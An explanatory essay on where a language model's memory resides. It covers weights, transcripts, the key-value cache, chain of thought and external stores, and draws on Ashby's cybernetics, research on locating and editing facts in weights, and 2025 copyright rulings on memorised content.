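# Where a language model's memory resides: weights, context window, key-value cache or external scratchpad

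## How a language model carries information from one token to the next

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude combine such a model with ordinary software. Training sets the numbers inside the network, and these normally don't change when people use the model. Yet an assistant can answer a question about something the user mentioned an hour or a week earlier. The information must be kept somewhere in the meantime, and researchers use the word "memory" for several different places where it can be.

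### One turn of a chat

When a user types a question into a chat window, the software that receives it, which developers call the harness, assembles a transcript of the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of any tools the model may use, the earlier messages and replies, and finally the new question. A small program converts this text into a list of integers, each standing for one token in the model's vocabulary. The network processes the list in a single run, called a forward pass, and produces probabilities for the next token. Another small program draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the list. The process repeats with the longer list until the program draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

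In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a greeting, a one-word reply and a request to describe language models make up 30 tokens of input. The answer is 309 tokens long, so the model went through the loop about 309 times. On every pass after the first, the input included the unfinished answer, which is why the end of a long sentence can agree with its beginning.

Agents, which are assistants that can act as well as talk, run a second loop around this one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The model may output a request to run a command, such as one that prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the result to the transcript, and calls the model again with the whole transcript. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, and a single turn can take hundreds of calls. Codex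 avoids rewriting earlier parts of the transcript. If the working directory changes halfway through, for example, the harness appends a message giving the new directory. However, once the transcript passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, which is called compaction.

### Inside the network

The weights are the numbers set during training that determine how the network turns input into output. They store what the model learned from an enormous body of text, including grammar, conversational habits and facts, such as that satay sauce contains peanuts. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey that compares memory in brains and machines, points out that the weights freeze when training ends, so the model has no knowledge of anything later. The weights also hold facts as probabilities rather than exact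 records, so a model can state something false as if it were recalling a fact.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes during a forward pass. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. In the first layers, the vector represents little more than the token itself, but by the last layer it contains the information the network uses to predict the next token. The weights are the same for every conversation, while the activations depend on the input, and the computer can discard them after the pass.

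Attention moves information between positions. In each attention layer, the network computes three vectors for every position: a key (rather like a label), a value (the content to be passed on) and a query. The layer compares the current position's query with the keys at earlier positions and adds a mixture of their values, weighted towards the best matches, to the current residual stream. The word "peanut" can therefore affect a prediction thousands of tokens later. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as a working memory that the model searches by content. Some newer designs replace part of it with recurrent layers, which compress everything so far into a fixed-size state and lose some detail.

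The context window is the span of tokens a model can use when it produces the next one. OpenAI defines its size as the maximum number of tokens a single request can use, including the input, the reply and any reasoning text. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of a million tokens for most current Claude models. If the transcript outgrows the window, the harness has to drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Models also don't use everything in the window equally well. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count rises, and *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites repeated findings that models do worst with material in the middle of a long input.

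The keys and values of an earlier token stay the same when more text follows it, so the server can store them in the key-value cache and compute only the newest position at each step. Providers also keep the cache from one reply to the next. OpenAI says its prompt cache stores keys and values, not the tokens themselves, and that a later request can reuse them only if it begins with exactly the same tokens. If a word near the start changes, the server must recompute everything after it. Entries are stored on individual machines, so a request sent to a different machine can't use them. Entries also expire. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default of five minutes after the last use, with an hour available at a higher price; OpenAI offers a minimum of 30 minutes or 12 hours on its recent models. In an ordinary chat, an expired cache adds expense and delay but loses no information, because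 the server can recompute the keys and values from the transcript. By OpenAI's figures, processing a shared opening across ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without the cache.

Many models also write reasoning text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It is generated token by token in the same loop and takes up room in the same window. A hard problem may need tens of thousands of tokens of it, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. It is one kind of scratchpad, which is any text a model writes for its own later use, in the window or in a file. Users of commercial models seldom see the chain of thought in full. Anthropic shows at most a summary and sends the complete reasoning to the client in encrypted form, which the client returns unchanged with the next request. Recent Claude models then keep reasoning from earlier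 turns in the window by default, while for older ones the server removes it. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read the raw text, though OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop it once the model has given its final answer.

### What "stateless" means

A system's state is the information about its present that, together with future input, is enough to predict its future behaviour. Engineers describe a call to a language model as stateless because the network itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. A call does not change the weights. If two requests contain the same tokens, the network produces the same probabilities for both, apart from small rounding differences, regardless of how much time has passed or what other conversations it has processed in between. For a chat to continue, something outside the network has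 to supply the earlier part again.

With Anthropic's basic interface, the client, which is the program that calls the model, keeps the conversation history and sends all of it with every request. In Anthropic's example, the opening greeting takes 12 input tokens, and the follow-up request takes 30 because it also includes the greeting and the reply to it.

The provider's server can store the conversation instead. OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, and saves conversation objects without that limit, so the client only has to send the new message and an identifier. OpenAI calls this interface stateful, but the state is a stored transcript. Each generation request is still independent of the others, and OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens as input each time. Anthropic is testing a similar arrangement in which a stored thread expires five minutes after the last request. Bolin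 reports that Codex doesn't use such storage and resends everything, chiefly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data.

A developer can therefore include "synthetic" assistant messages, which are replies that Claude never gave. Anthropic permits this, and the network has no separate record of the conversation to compare them with, only its weights and the text in its context window. Ordinary software on Anthropic's server does verify a cryptographic signature on each block of reasoning, and it returns an error if someone has altered the block. For some accounts, Anthropic also rejects a request if the messages before such a block have changed.

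### The peanut allergy

On Monday, a user tells an assistant about a peanut allergy. On Friday, the user asks for a noodle recipe and gets one without peanuts. Nobody retrained the model that week, so where was the information about the allergy stored between the two requests?

The user may not be able to tell why the recipe has no peanuts. If Friday's question continued Monday's chat, the harness probably sent the old message along with the new one. If it opened a new chat, a program might have saved a note on Monday and pasted it in on Friday. The recipe might also lack peanuts by chance, since many noodle dishes do. Five places could in principle have held the information, and they differ considerably in how it gets in and out.

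| Place | What writes it | What reads it | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training and any later fine-tuning; an ordinary chat writes nothing | Every forward pass | Until the developer retrains or withdraws the model | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public, but only as numbers |
| Transcript | The user, the model, tools and the harness, each by adding text | The network, when the harness places the text in the context window | As long as the client or the provider keeps it | The client and the provider; the user sees the messages but often not the developer's instructions |
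| Key-value cache | The forward pass, as it processes each token | Attention, in later forward passes | For one reply, or for minutes to hours between requests | Whoever runs the model, as arrays of numbers; customers see only how many tokens came from the cache |
| Chain of thought | The model, before or between parts of its answer | Later forward passes, while the text is in the window | Until the end of the turn, or as long as the transcript if the provider keeps it there | The provider; customers usually get a summary, and users of open-weight models can read all of it |
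| External store | The harness, the user, or the model through a tool | The harness or a search tool, which copies selected contents into the window | Until someone deletes it | Anyone with access to the file or database |

The last column matters when the user asks the company to forget the allergy. An engineer can delete a line from a file and show afterwards that it is gone. Doing the same for a fact that training has spread over billions of weights is harder. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) accordingly rate stores outside the model as strongest for tracing and deleting what a system holds, and memory inside the model as weakest.

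### What researchers count as memory

Recent surveys sort memory along similar lines. Liang and colleagues distinguish parametric memory (the weights) from working memory in the context window and external memory in databases. Zhang and colleagues add a class for records of past events that a system replays to stay consistent across sessions. They describe every kind of memory by where it is, how long it persists, and how it is written and read. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (Shan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses categories from psychology, in which the incoming prompt corresponds to sensory memory, the context window to short-term memory, and databases and similar stores outside the network to long-term memory.

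The labels for memory are loose enough that researchers classify the key-value cache in three different ways. Liang and colleagues treat it as working memory, because it is the form the context window's contents take in the machine. Han and colleagues group it with the weights as "parametric" memory, because both belong to the model's internal computation, although the cache may last five minutes and the weights as long as the model. Zhoubian and colleagues call it implicit memory, because the forward pass fills and reads it automatically, with no separate command to store or retrieve anything.

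Researchers also disagree about what counts as memory. Zhang and colleagues include any persistent state that is written during training or use, that the system can address later, and that reliably affects the output. Han and colleagues require decisions about what to store, when to revise it and when to delete it, so they do not count a long context window or a search tool as memory by itself. An assistant that simply receives Monday's message again on Friday would not meet their definition. Zhoubian and colleagues exclude pretrained weights, which encode knowledge but do not change with experience, as well as prompts and databases that outside software manages. Of the five places in the table, only the cache clearly meets this last definition.

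Zhoubian and colleagues attribute much of this variety to surveys that apply the word "memory" at different levels of the system, some to the network alone and others to the network with its harness and files. The system boundary is the choice of which parts count as the system and which as its environment. In 1956, the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby linked this choice to memory in machines generally.

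## Ashby's argument that memory depends on what the observer can see

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. One chapter covers the black box, a system that an observer can study only by acting on it and recording what it does. For most of the chapter, Ashby assumes that the observer can see everything relevant to the box's condition, like a ship's engineer in front of a complete set of dials. In sections 6/20 to 6/22, he considers what happens when the observer can see only part of it.

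Ashby expected hidden variables to matter in psychology, because a psychologist cannot directly observe events in the brain of a patient or of a rat in a maze. A system with hidden variables can appear to do miraculous things. Ashby gives the example of a conjuring trick, which amazes the audience only because they cannot see all the variables that matter. He suggests that some of the brain's apparent foresight and intelligence might seem miraculous for the same reason.

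### Two observers of one box

The main example is a box with two interacting parts, A and Z, and an input, I, that affects both. Part A shows a certain behaviour, B, only when the input has the value α and Z is in the condition y. Z is in the condition y only if the input had the value μ one step earlier. A short run could go like this, if the input before step 1 was not μ:

| Step | Input I | Part Z | Does A show B? |
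|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | not y | no |
| 2 | μ | not y | no |
| 3 | α | y | yes |
| 4 | α | not y | no |

Observer One can see both parts and the input, and reports that B appears whenever Z is at y and the input is α. This rule refers only to the present. Observer Two can see the input and A, but not Z. The input is the same at steps 1, 3 and 4, yet B appears only at step 3, so Two cannot predict B from the present input. Two can predict B by looking one step back, because B appears whenever α follows μ.

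The two rules work equally well, because Z's present condition and the previous input correspond one to one. But the observers could still disagree about whether the box has memory. One can say it has none, because its present state fully accounts for B. Two can say it must have memory, because nobody could predict B without referring to the past. Ashby holds that both can be right, because One is talking about a system that consists of I, A and Z, and Two about a system that consists of I and A.

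Ashby then states a general rule for determinate systems, whose present state and input fix what they do next. An observer who sees only part of such a system, and so cannot predict it, may be able to restore predictability by taking its history into account, which amounts to assuming that it has some form of memory. The rule holds however long ago the relevant event occurred. If an event leaves a lasting trace, an observer can explain the later behaviour by the present trace or by the past event, and only the second explanation needs to mention memory. Ashby concludes that the possession of memory is "a relation between a system and an observer", and that it changes when the channel of communication between them changes.

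The next example is a digital calculator with a magnetic tape. Ten minutes ago, an operator either closed a switch, putting a plus on the tape, or left it open, putting a minus there. The calculator will now produce a 1 if it reads a plus and a 2 if it reads a minus. An observer who can examine the tape predicts the number from its current mark, but one who cannot must ask what the operator did ten minutes ago, and will insist that the machine has memory. Again, the observers mean different things by "the machine", since only one includes the tape.

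Ashby also imagines visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The visitor can't explain this until the friend says that a car ran over the dog six months ago. Saying that the dog shows memory explains its behaviour by that past event instead of by its present state, which nobody in the room can see. Ashby warns that the phrase "has memory" makes memory sound like a thing the dog has, as it might have a patch of black hair. People may then look for this thing and find that it has very curious properties.

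Ashby reaches the same conclusion in a later chapter, using sequences of letters. In English, the chance that a *t* follows an *s* depends on what came before the *s*, with *t* being common after *es* and rare after *ds*. Some dependencies span much more text. Ashby notes that a sentence is more likely to end with Kantian transcendentalism in a book that opens with the eighteenth-century university than in one that opens with the modern racehorse. The current letter or word is therefore not enough to make a good prediction of what comes next.

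Ashby's remedy is to redefine the state. Suppose a system produces only the letters C and D, and always produces D after CC and C after DC. An observer who knows only that the latest letter is C can't tell what comes next, but one who treats the last two letters as a single state can. If the next value depends on the last *n* values, the state has to be a list of those *n* values. The observer then doesn't have to appeal to the past separately, because the present state includes it.

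### When two histories leave a system in the same state

Mathematicians have since given "state" an exact definition that does not require opening the box. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, starts from a rule *f* that gives the output after every possible sequence of inputs, which is everything an experimenter could learn from the outside. Let ω and ω′ be two input histories, and let ων be ω followed by some further input ν. The histories are equivalent if

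*f*(ων) = *f*(ω′ν) for every possible ν.

Kalman defines a state as a class of equivalent histories. Two histories are equivalent if no later input would make the system's output differ between them. He credits the idea to the mathematician Anil Nerode, who published it in 1958.

The response of Ashby's box to later input depends on the past only through whether the last input was μ. Every history that ends in μ therefore leaves the box in one state, with Z at y, and every other history leaves it in a second state, with Z not at y. Observer Two could discover from the outside that the box keeps this distinction, but not that Z is the part that keeps it. Kalman points out that any two minimal descriptions of the same input-output behaviour are identical apart from the labels on their states. An observer can therefore infer from behaviour which distinctions a system must preserve, but not which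 component preserves them.

For a chat model, this definition must allow for chance, because sampling is random. In *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, two histories are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow, an approach that goes back to Crutchfield and Young in 1989. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends this to systems with inputs, where a history must include past outputs as well as past inputs. Past outputs matter in a chat because the same question can get different replies in different runs, and the model's later output depends on which reply it gave.

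Two transcripts therefore leave a chat model in the same state if, whatever the user writes next, every possible reply has the same probability after both. Few different transcripts would pass this test exactly, because almost any change of wording will shift some probability slightly. If we only want to predict whether Friday's recipe will contain peanuts, few differences between transcripts matter much besides whether they mention the allergy.

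Systems theorists often use the word "memory" for the state itself. The lecture slides *State Construction* include the line "The state = the memory" and explain that the state contains all the information about the past that is relevant to future behaviour. In that sense Z is the box's memory, and Observer One sees it directly. Ashby uses the word for explaining behaviour by past events, which is unnecessary once the state is visible, so the two observers disagree partly about what "memory" means.

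Ashby's point that the observers are describing different systems can also be stated mathematically. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) consider an agent and an environment that exchange actions and observations. They classify the same histories in three ways: by how the environment would respond to any actions, by how the agent would respond to any observations, and by what the two will do when connected. These classifications generally produce different states.

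In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random and another leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading. If the agent could leave the bit alone for any length of time, the accumulated readings could produce infinitely many different odds on its value, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. Baltieri and colleagues connect the environment to a controller that leaves the bit alone at most twice before resetting it. A model of the controller and environment together needs only finitely many states, although the environment itself is unchanged. How much of the past an observer must track therefore depends on which system the observer is trying to predict.

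### The transcript as the tape

In a chat, the transcript corresponds to the calculator's tape. Suppose a user continues Monday's chat on Friday by asking for a noodle recipe. An engineer with the weights and the full transcript can run the network to get the probability of every possible next token. The engineer does not have to ask what happened on Monday, because the relevant text is in the transcript now. Someone who sees only Friday's message and the reply is in the position of Observer Two. If two users send the same request and one gets a satay recipe while the other gets one with sesame, only the earlier messages explain the difference.

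Recent accounts of chat models reflect both points of view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the models memory-less functions, while *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes the conversation history as the only "memory" in most chat systems. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) accepts that the core model is stateless but notes that users often experience a fairly stable partner who "remembers" them. These accounts agree about the mechanism but differ in whether they count the transcript as part of the system.

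Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a dynamical system whose state is the last *c* tokens, where *c* is the length of the context window. At each step the oldest token drops out and the new token is added at the end. This is the same construction as Ashby's list of the last *n* values. Liu and colleagues write that the system has no "actual memory" and uses the data itself as a working memory. If each token is chosen deterministically, an outsider who reads the output can reconstruct the whole state after *c* steps, because by then the state consists entirely of output.

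That changes when the provider adds a system prompt, a set of instructions the user does not see. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, two small and long outdated models. They tried 100 different hidden prompts of one token each, gave the model ordinary sentences as the user's message, and always took the most probable next token. Even after 100 tokens of output, as many as 35% of the hidden prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B had produced exactly the same text. In a further test on GPT-2, optimising the user's message to tell the hidden prompts apart reduced the largest group of indistinguishable prompts to about 1% of the total, but did not eliminate it. The percentages would not carry over to current models with long instructions, but users of those models also can't assume that the visible text reveals the hidden part.

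Ashby's rule is limited, since he claimed only that an observer "may" be able to restore predictability. Observer Two could use the past in place of Z because Two had seen the input that set Z. A user who never saw the system prompt can only infer its contents from the replies. A similar problem arises when an experimenter asks a model to choose a number and keep it secret.

Even the engineer with the weights and the whole transcript can predict only the probability of each possible next token. Ashby discusses a similar case, a computer that reads random numbers from a long tape. Its output is indeterminate to an observer who cannot inspect the tape but determinate to one who has a copy. Likewise, an engineer who also had the random numbers used in sampling could predict the reply.

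### The trace has a place whoever looks

The most serious objection to Ashby is that the trace is in a definite physical place regardless of who is watching. If someone changes the plus on the tape to a minus, the calculator produces a 2 instead of a 1, and both observers see it. If someone holds Z away from y, behaviour B stops. If someone deletes the allergy from the transcript, recipes with peanuts become more likely, even if the user doesn't know about the deletion. It seems odd to call memory a relation to an observer when anyone can change the trace and get the same result.

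Ashby partly allows for this. He calls memory "not a wholly objective property" of a system and says that memory in the brain is "only partly objective". His argument also assumes that past events leave traces which persist and affect later behaviour. But in one sentence he goes further and denies that memory is "an objective something" that a system either possesses or lacks. If "memory" there meant the trace, the calculator's tape would be a counterexample. The sentence is defensible only in Ashby's sense of the word, in which invoking memory means explaining the present by the past because the observer cannot see part of the system.

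Whether an observer must invoke the past depends on what that observer can see, so one extra dial can change the answer. The trace is in the same part of the system whoever is observing, so Z carries it even if Observer Two has no way of finding that out.

The trace can also differ from what happened. A developer could insert a synthetic reply that acknowledges a peanut allergy the user never mentioned, and the next recipe would probably contain no peanuts. An engineer who read the transcript would predict this, but someone who relied on a perfect memory of what the user said would not. Ashby's observers could use the past event in place of the present trace only because the two corresponded exactly; when they differ, the model's behaviour depends on the trace.

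To locate the trace, an experimenter has to show that a part of the system differs according to what happened earlier, and that changing only that part changes the behaviour. A server log may also contain Monday's message, but if the harness never reads the log, deleting it will not affect the recipe. If the harness supplies both the old message and a saved note about the allergy, however, removing either one may make no difference, although both carry the information. It is also better to replace the plus on the calculator's tape with a minus than to tear out the tape. Tearing it out might stop the calculator from producing any number, which would not show what the tape had recorded.

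The scale of observation can also affect how precisely a memory can be located. In the same chapter, Ashby asks whether the brewing industry in England is localised. An excise officer, who knows which buildings in a district belong to the trade, will say yes, but a map-maker, who can't mark any one county as its seat, will say no. Ashby considers both correct. Monday's message occupies a few identifiable lines of the transcript, but training may have spread a fact over so many weights that it is "in the weights" without being in any single one.

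Later writers have used Ashby's argument to question the line between a machine and its surroundings. *Ashby's notion of memory and the ontology of technical evolution* (2009) takes from Ashby the idea that a machine can learn without possessing memory if it can get the information it needs about the past from the present state of its environment. A model with fixed weights that reads Monday's message on Friday fits this description fairly well. The article concludes that a learning machine and its environment together constitute memory through their continuous interaction. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) quotes a related passage from a 1960 book by Ashby, which calls the dividing line between organism and environment "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary". Philosophers debating the extended mind dispute a similar line. Moving the line can change whether people credit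 the memory to the model or to its surroundings, but it doesn't change which file the message is stored in.

Where memory is stored has practical consequences. *Irresponsible Counselors* gives the example of a model that offers harmful advice in one session. Unless outside software keeps a record, nothing in the model commits it to correcting the advice in the next session, so a claim that the model "has promised" not to do it again is empty. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends that people ask where the information is stored, kept and reused, and under what policy, instead of asking whether the model remembers them.

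The 2009 article is right that a transcript has no effect without a machine that can read it. But this doesn't mean the allergy is equally in both, since the same weights serve users with and without allergies and only the transcripts differ. The weights supply the knowledge that satay sauce contains peanuts, which the recipe also depends on.

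## Weights: what training stores and what a conversation leaves unchanged

A network starts with random weights and produces nonsense. During training, a program feeds it a stretch of text and compares its probabilities for each next token with the token that actually follows. The size of the mismatch is called the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and every weight *w* then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

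*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the text is a recipe that lists ground peanuts under "satay sauce", the step makes "peanuts" slightly more probable after similar words. The network learns grammar, arithmetic and the contents of satay sauce through the same kind of step, without any explicit instruction to store a fact, and texts on unrelated subjects adjust the same weights.

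A model retrieves a stored fact through a forward pass. Given the words "satay sauce contains", for example, it assigns a high probability to "peanuts". But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had stored that answer. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum in training.

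### Feed-forward layers as stores addressed by patterns

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward part, which processes every token position separately and holds about two thirds of the layer's weights in the standard design. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that it works as a store addressed by patterns. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

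**y** = Σᵢ max(0, **x** · **k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ

where **x** is the vector at the current position, the **k**ᵢ are the rows of one weight matrix (the "keys") and the **v**ᵢ are the rows of a second (the "values"). The better a key matches **x**, the more of its value the layer adds to the residual stream. These are not the keys and values in the key-value cache. Attention computes those afresh from each text, while training fixes these.

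Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they found the 25 passages of training text that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", another to passages about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, and those in the upper layers to topics.

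The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's highest-ranked token matched the next word of its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but most values still had no such simple interpretation. A typical input also activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair, so on this account a prediction usually comes from many entries added together.

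### Locating a fact and changing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where a model retrieves a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one internal vector to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that vector carries information about the fact.

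The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the contribution of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the network processes the end of the subject's name.

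Causal tracing changes activations, so Meng and colleagues also tested the weights. They treated the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, *W*, as a table that returns a value vector for each key vector. In their version, a key is the whole pattern of coefficients that the first matrix produces for a subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed its key **k**\* by averaging over several texts that mention it, and searched for a value **v**\* that would make the model answer "Paris". Then they changed the matrix to

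*Ŵ* = *W* + **Λ**(*C*⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ, with **Λ** = (**v**\* − *W***k**\*) / ((*C*⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k**\*)

The matrix *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text and steers the change away from them. Multiplying *Ŵ* by **k**\* gives exactly **v**\*, so one calculation stores the new fact. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, this method, called ROME, raised the share of target answers from 22.2% before editing to 99.8%.

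This doesn't by itself show where the record was held, although it resembles the test that located the mark on Ashby's tape, where changing one part changed the output. A technician could also make the calculator print a 2 by rewiring its printer, even if the printer had never held the record of the switch.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing results barely predicted which layers of a language model were best to edit. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and then edited each fact at several different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is strongest. At layer 6, where the editing method ROME is usually applied, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was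 close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where the tracing effect was weak.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer a related explanation based on two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue and, at all but a few layers, replaced the activations for her name with those from the same question about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the unchanged layers were enough to retrieve the fact. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them,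 and most could also be retrieved through at least one alternative set of layers. An edit may therefore succeed by interfering with a necessary step, wherever the rest of the fact is stored. The redundancy should also make a fact hard to delete, since the model can still retrieve it through another set of layers when one is blocked.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found even stronger evidence against the idea that a successful edit reveals a location. They trained small edits to make a 7-billion-weight model answer more truthfully. Editing 16 attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that an earlier method had singled out worked about as well as retraining the whole model for truthfulness, and so did editing 16 heads chosen at random. When they tried editing 24 heads one at a time, five were enough on their own. Truthfulness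 is a broader trait than knowing where the Space Needle is, and attention heads are not feed-forward layers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ROME.

It is also unclear how much of a fact an edit changes. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes models edited to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", which suggests that the edit had linked her name to the word largely regardless of the rest of the sentence. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found a flaw in many tests of editing, which supply the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model is producing it. When the model had to continue from its own output instead, success rates fell for every editing method.

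Some edits to a model's weights affect more than the fact they target. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, using a method that spreads the change over several layers. They compared the model's internal features, patterns of activation that tend to go with a recognisable subject, before and after editing. In the edits they examined, the changed features included some for the names of the old and new answers and some for the surrounding history and geography.

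These experiments are good evidence that the weights store facts and that feed-forward layers play a large part in retrieving them. They don't justify locating a fact in a single layer.

### How much the weights can hold

Researchers measure capacity by training models on random data, whose information content they can calculate exactly. Random data also prevents a model from working out the answer by a general rule.

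Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models of many sizes on these biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to account for the models' accuracy. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter (a parameter is a single weight). At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Storing each weight in 8 bits made no difference, but storing it in 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

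Models without any feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits after 1,000 exposures. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, and the account of feed-forward layers as memories describes only where ordinary models tend to store them.

Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. They calculated how many fewer bits it took to encode the data with a model's help than without it, and counted the difference as memorised. As they added more data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added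 precision was not used to store data.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that models in earlier work were tuned and trained too little. They searched for the smallest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts without error, seeing each fact up to 40,000 times. The necessary width (the length of the vector at each position) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could learn many more facts. But every person or place in their data had its own token, and the table of vectors for those tokens grew with the data. For the largest set, of 49,920 facts, the table made up 99% of all parameters. Counting all parameters, including the table, capacity on the larger sets was 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

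The number also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels. Estimates for models trained on random material range from roughly 1 to 4 bits per parameter, and most of those models were far smaller than commercial ones. No one has measured a large commercial model this way, because no one knows exactly how much information its training text contains.

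### Whether weights contain copies

A model's capacity limits how much of its training text it can store word for word. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text. When they trained small models on enough deduplicated text, the models completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen. But Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models are more likely to reproduce text verbatim if it recurs in the training data, and that removing duplicates reduces this risk. The lyrics of a popular song appear on many websites and take up perhaps 16,000 bits as plain text, so a large model has ample room for the lyrics of thousands of songs.

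Two courts ruled on such questions within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular training texts and that their parameters only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court found for GEMA on the main points. It concluded that the models contained the lyrics, because the matching outputs were too long to be coincidence. In the court's view, a work stored only as probability values spread over a model's parameters is still a copy under German and European copyright law if someone can make the work perceptible again. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining permits copying for analysis but doesn't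 cover memorised works. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was not final.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself for lack of evidence that it had taken place in the United Kingdom, but still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. She held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one because, although training on Getty's pictures had altered the weights, they had never stored the pictures. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

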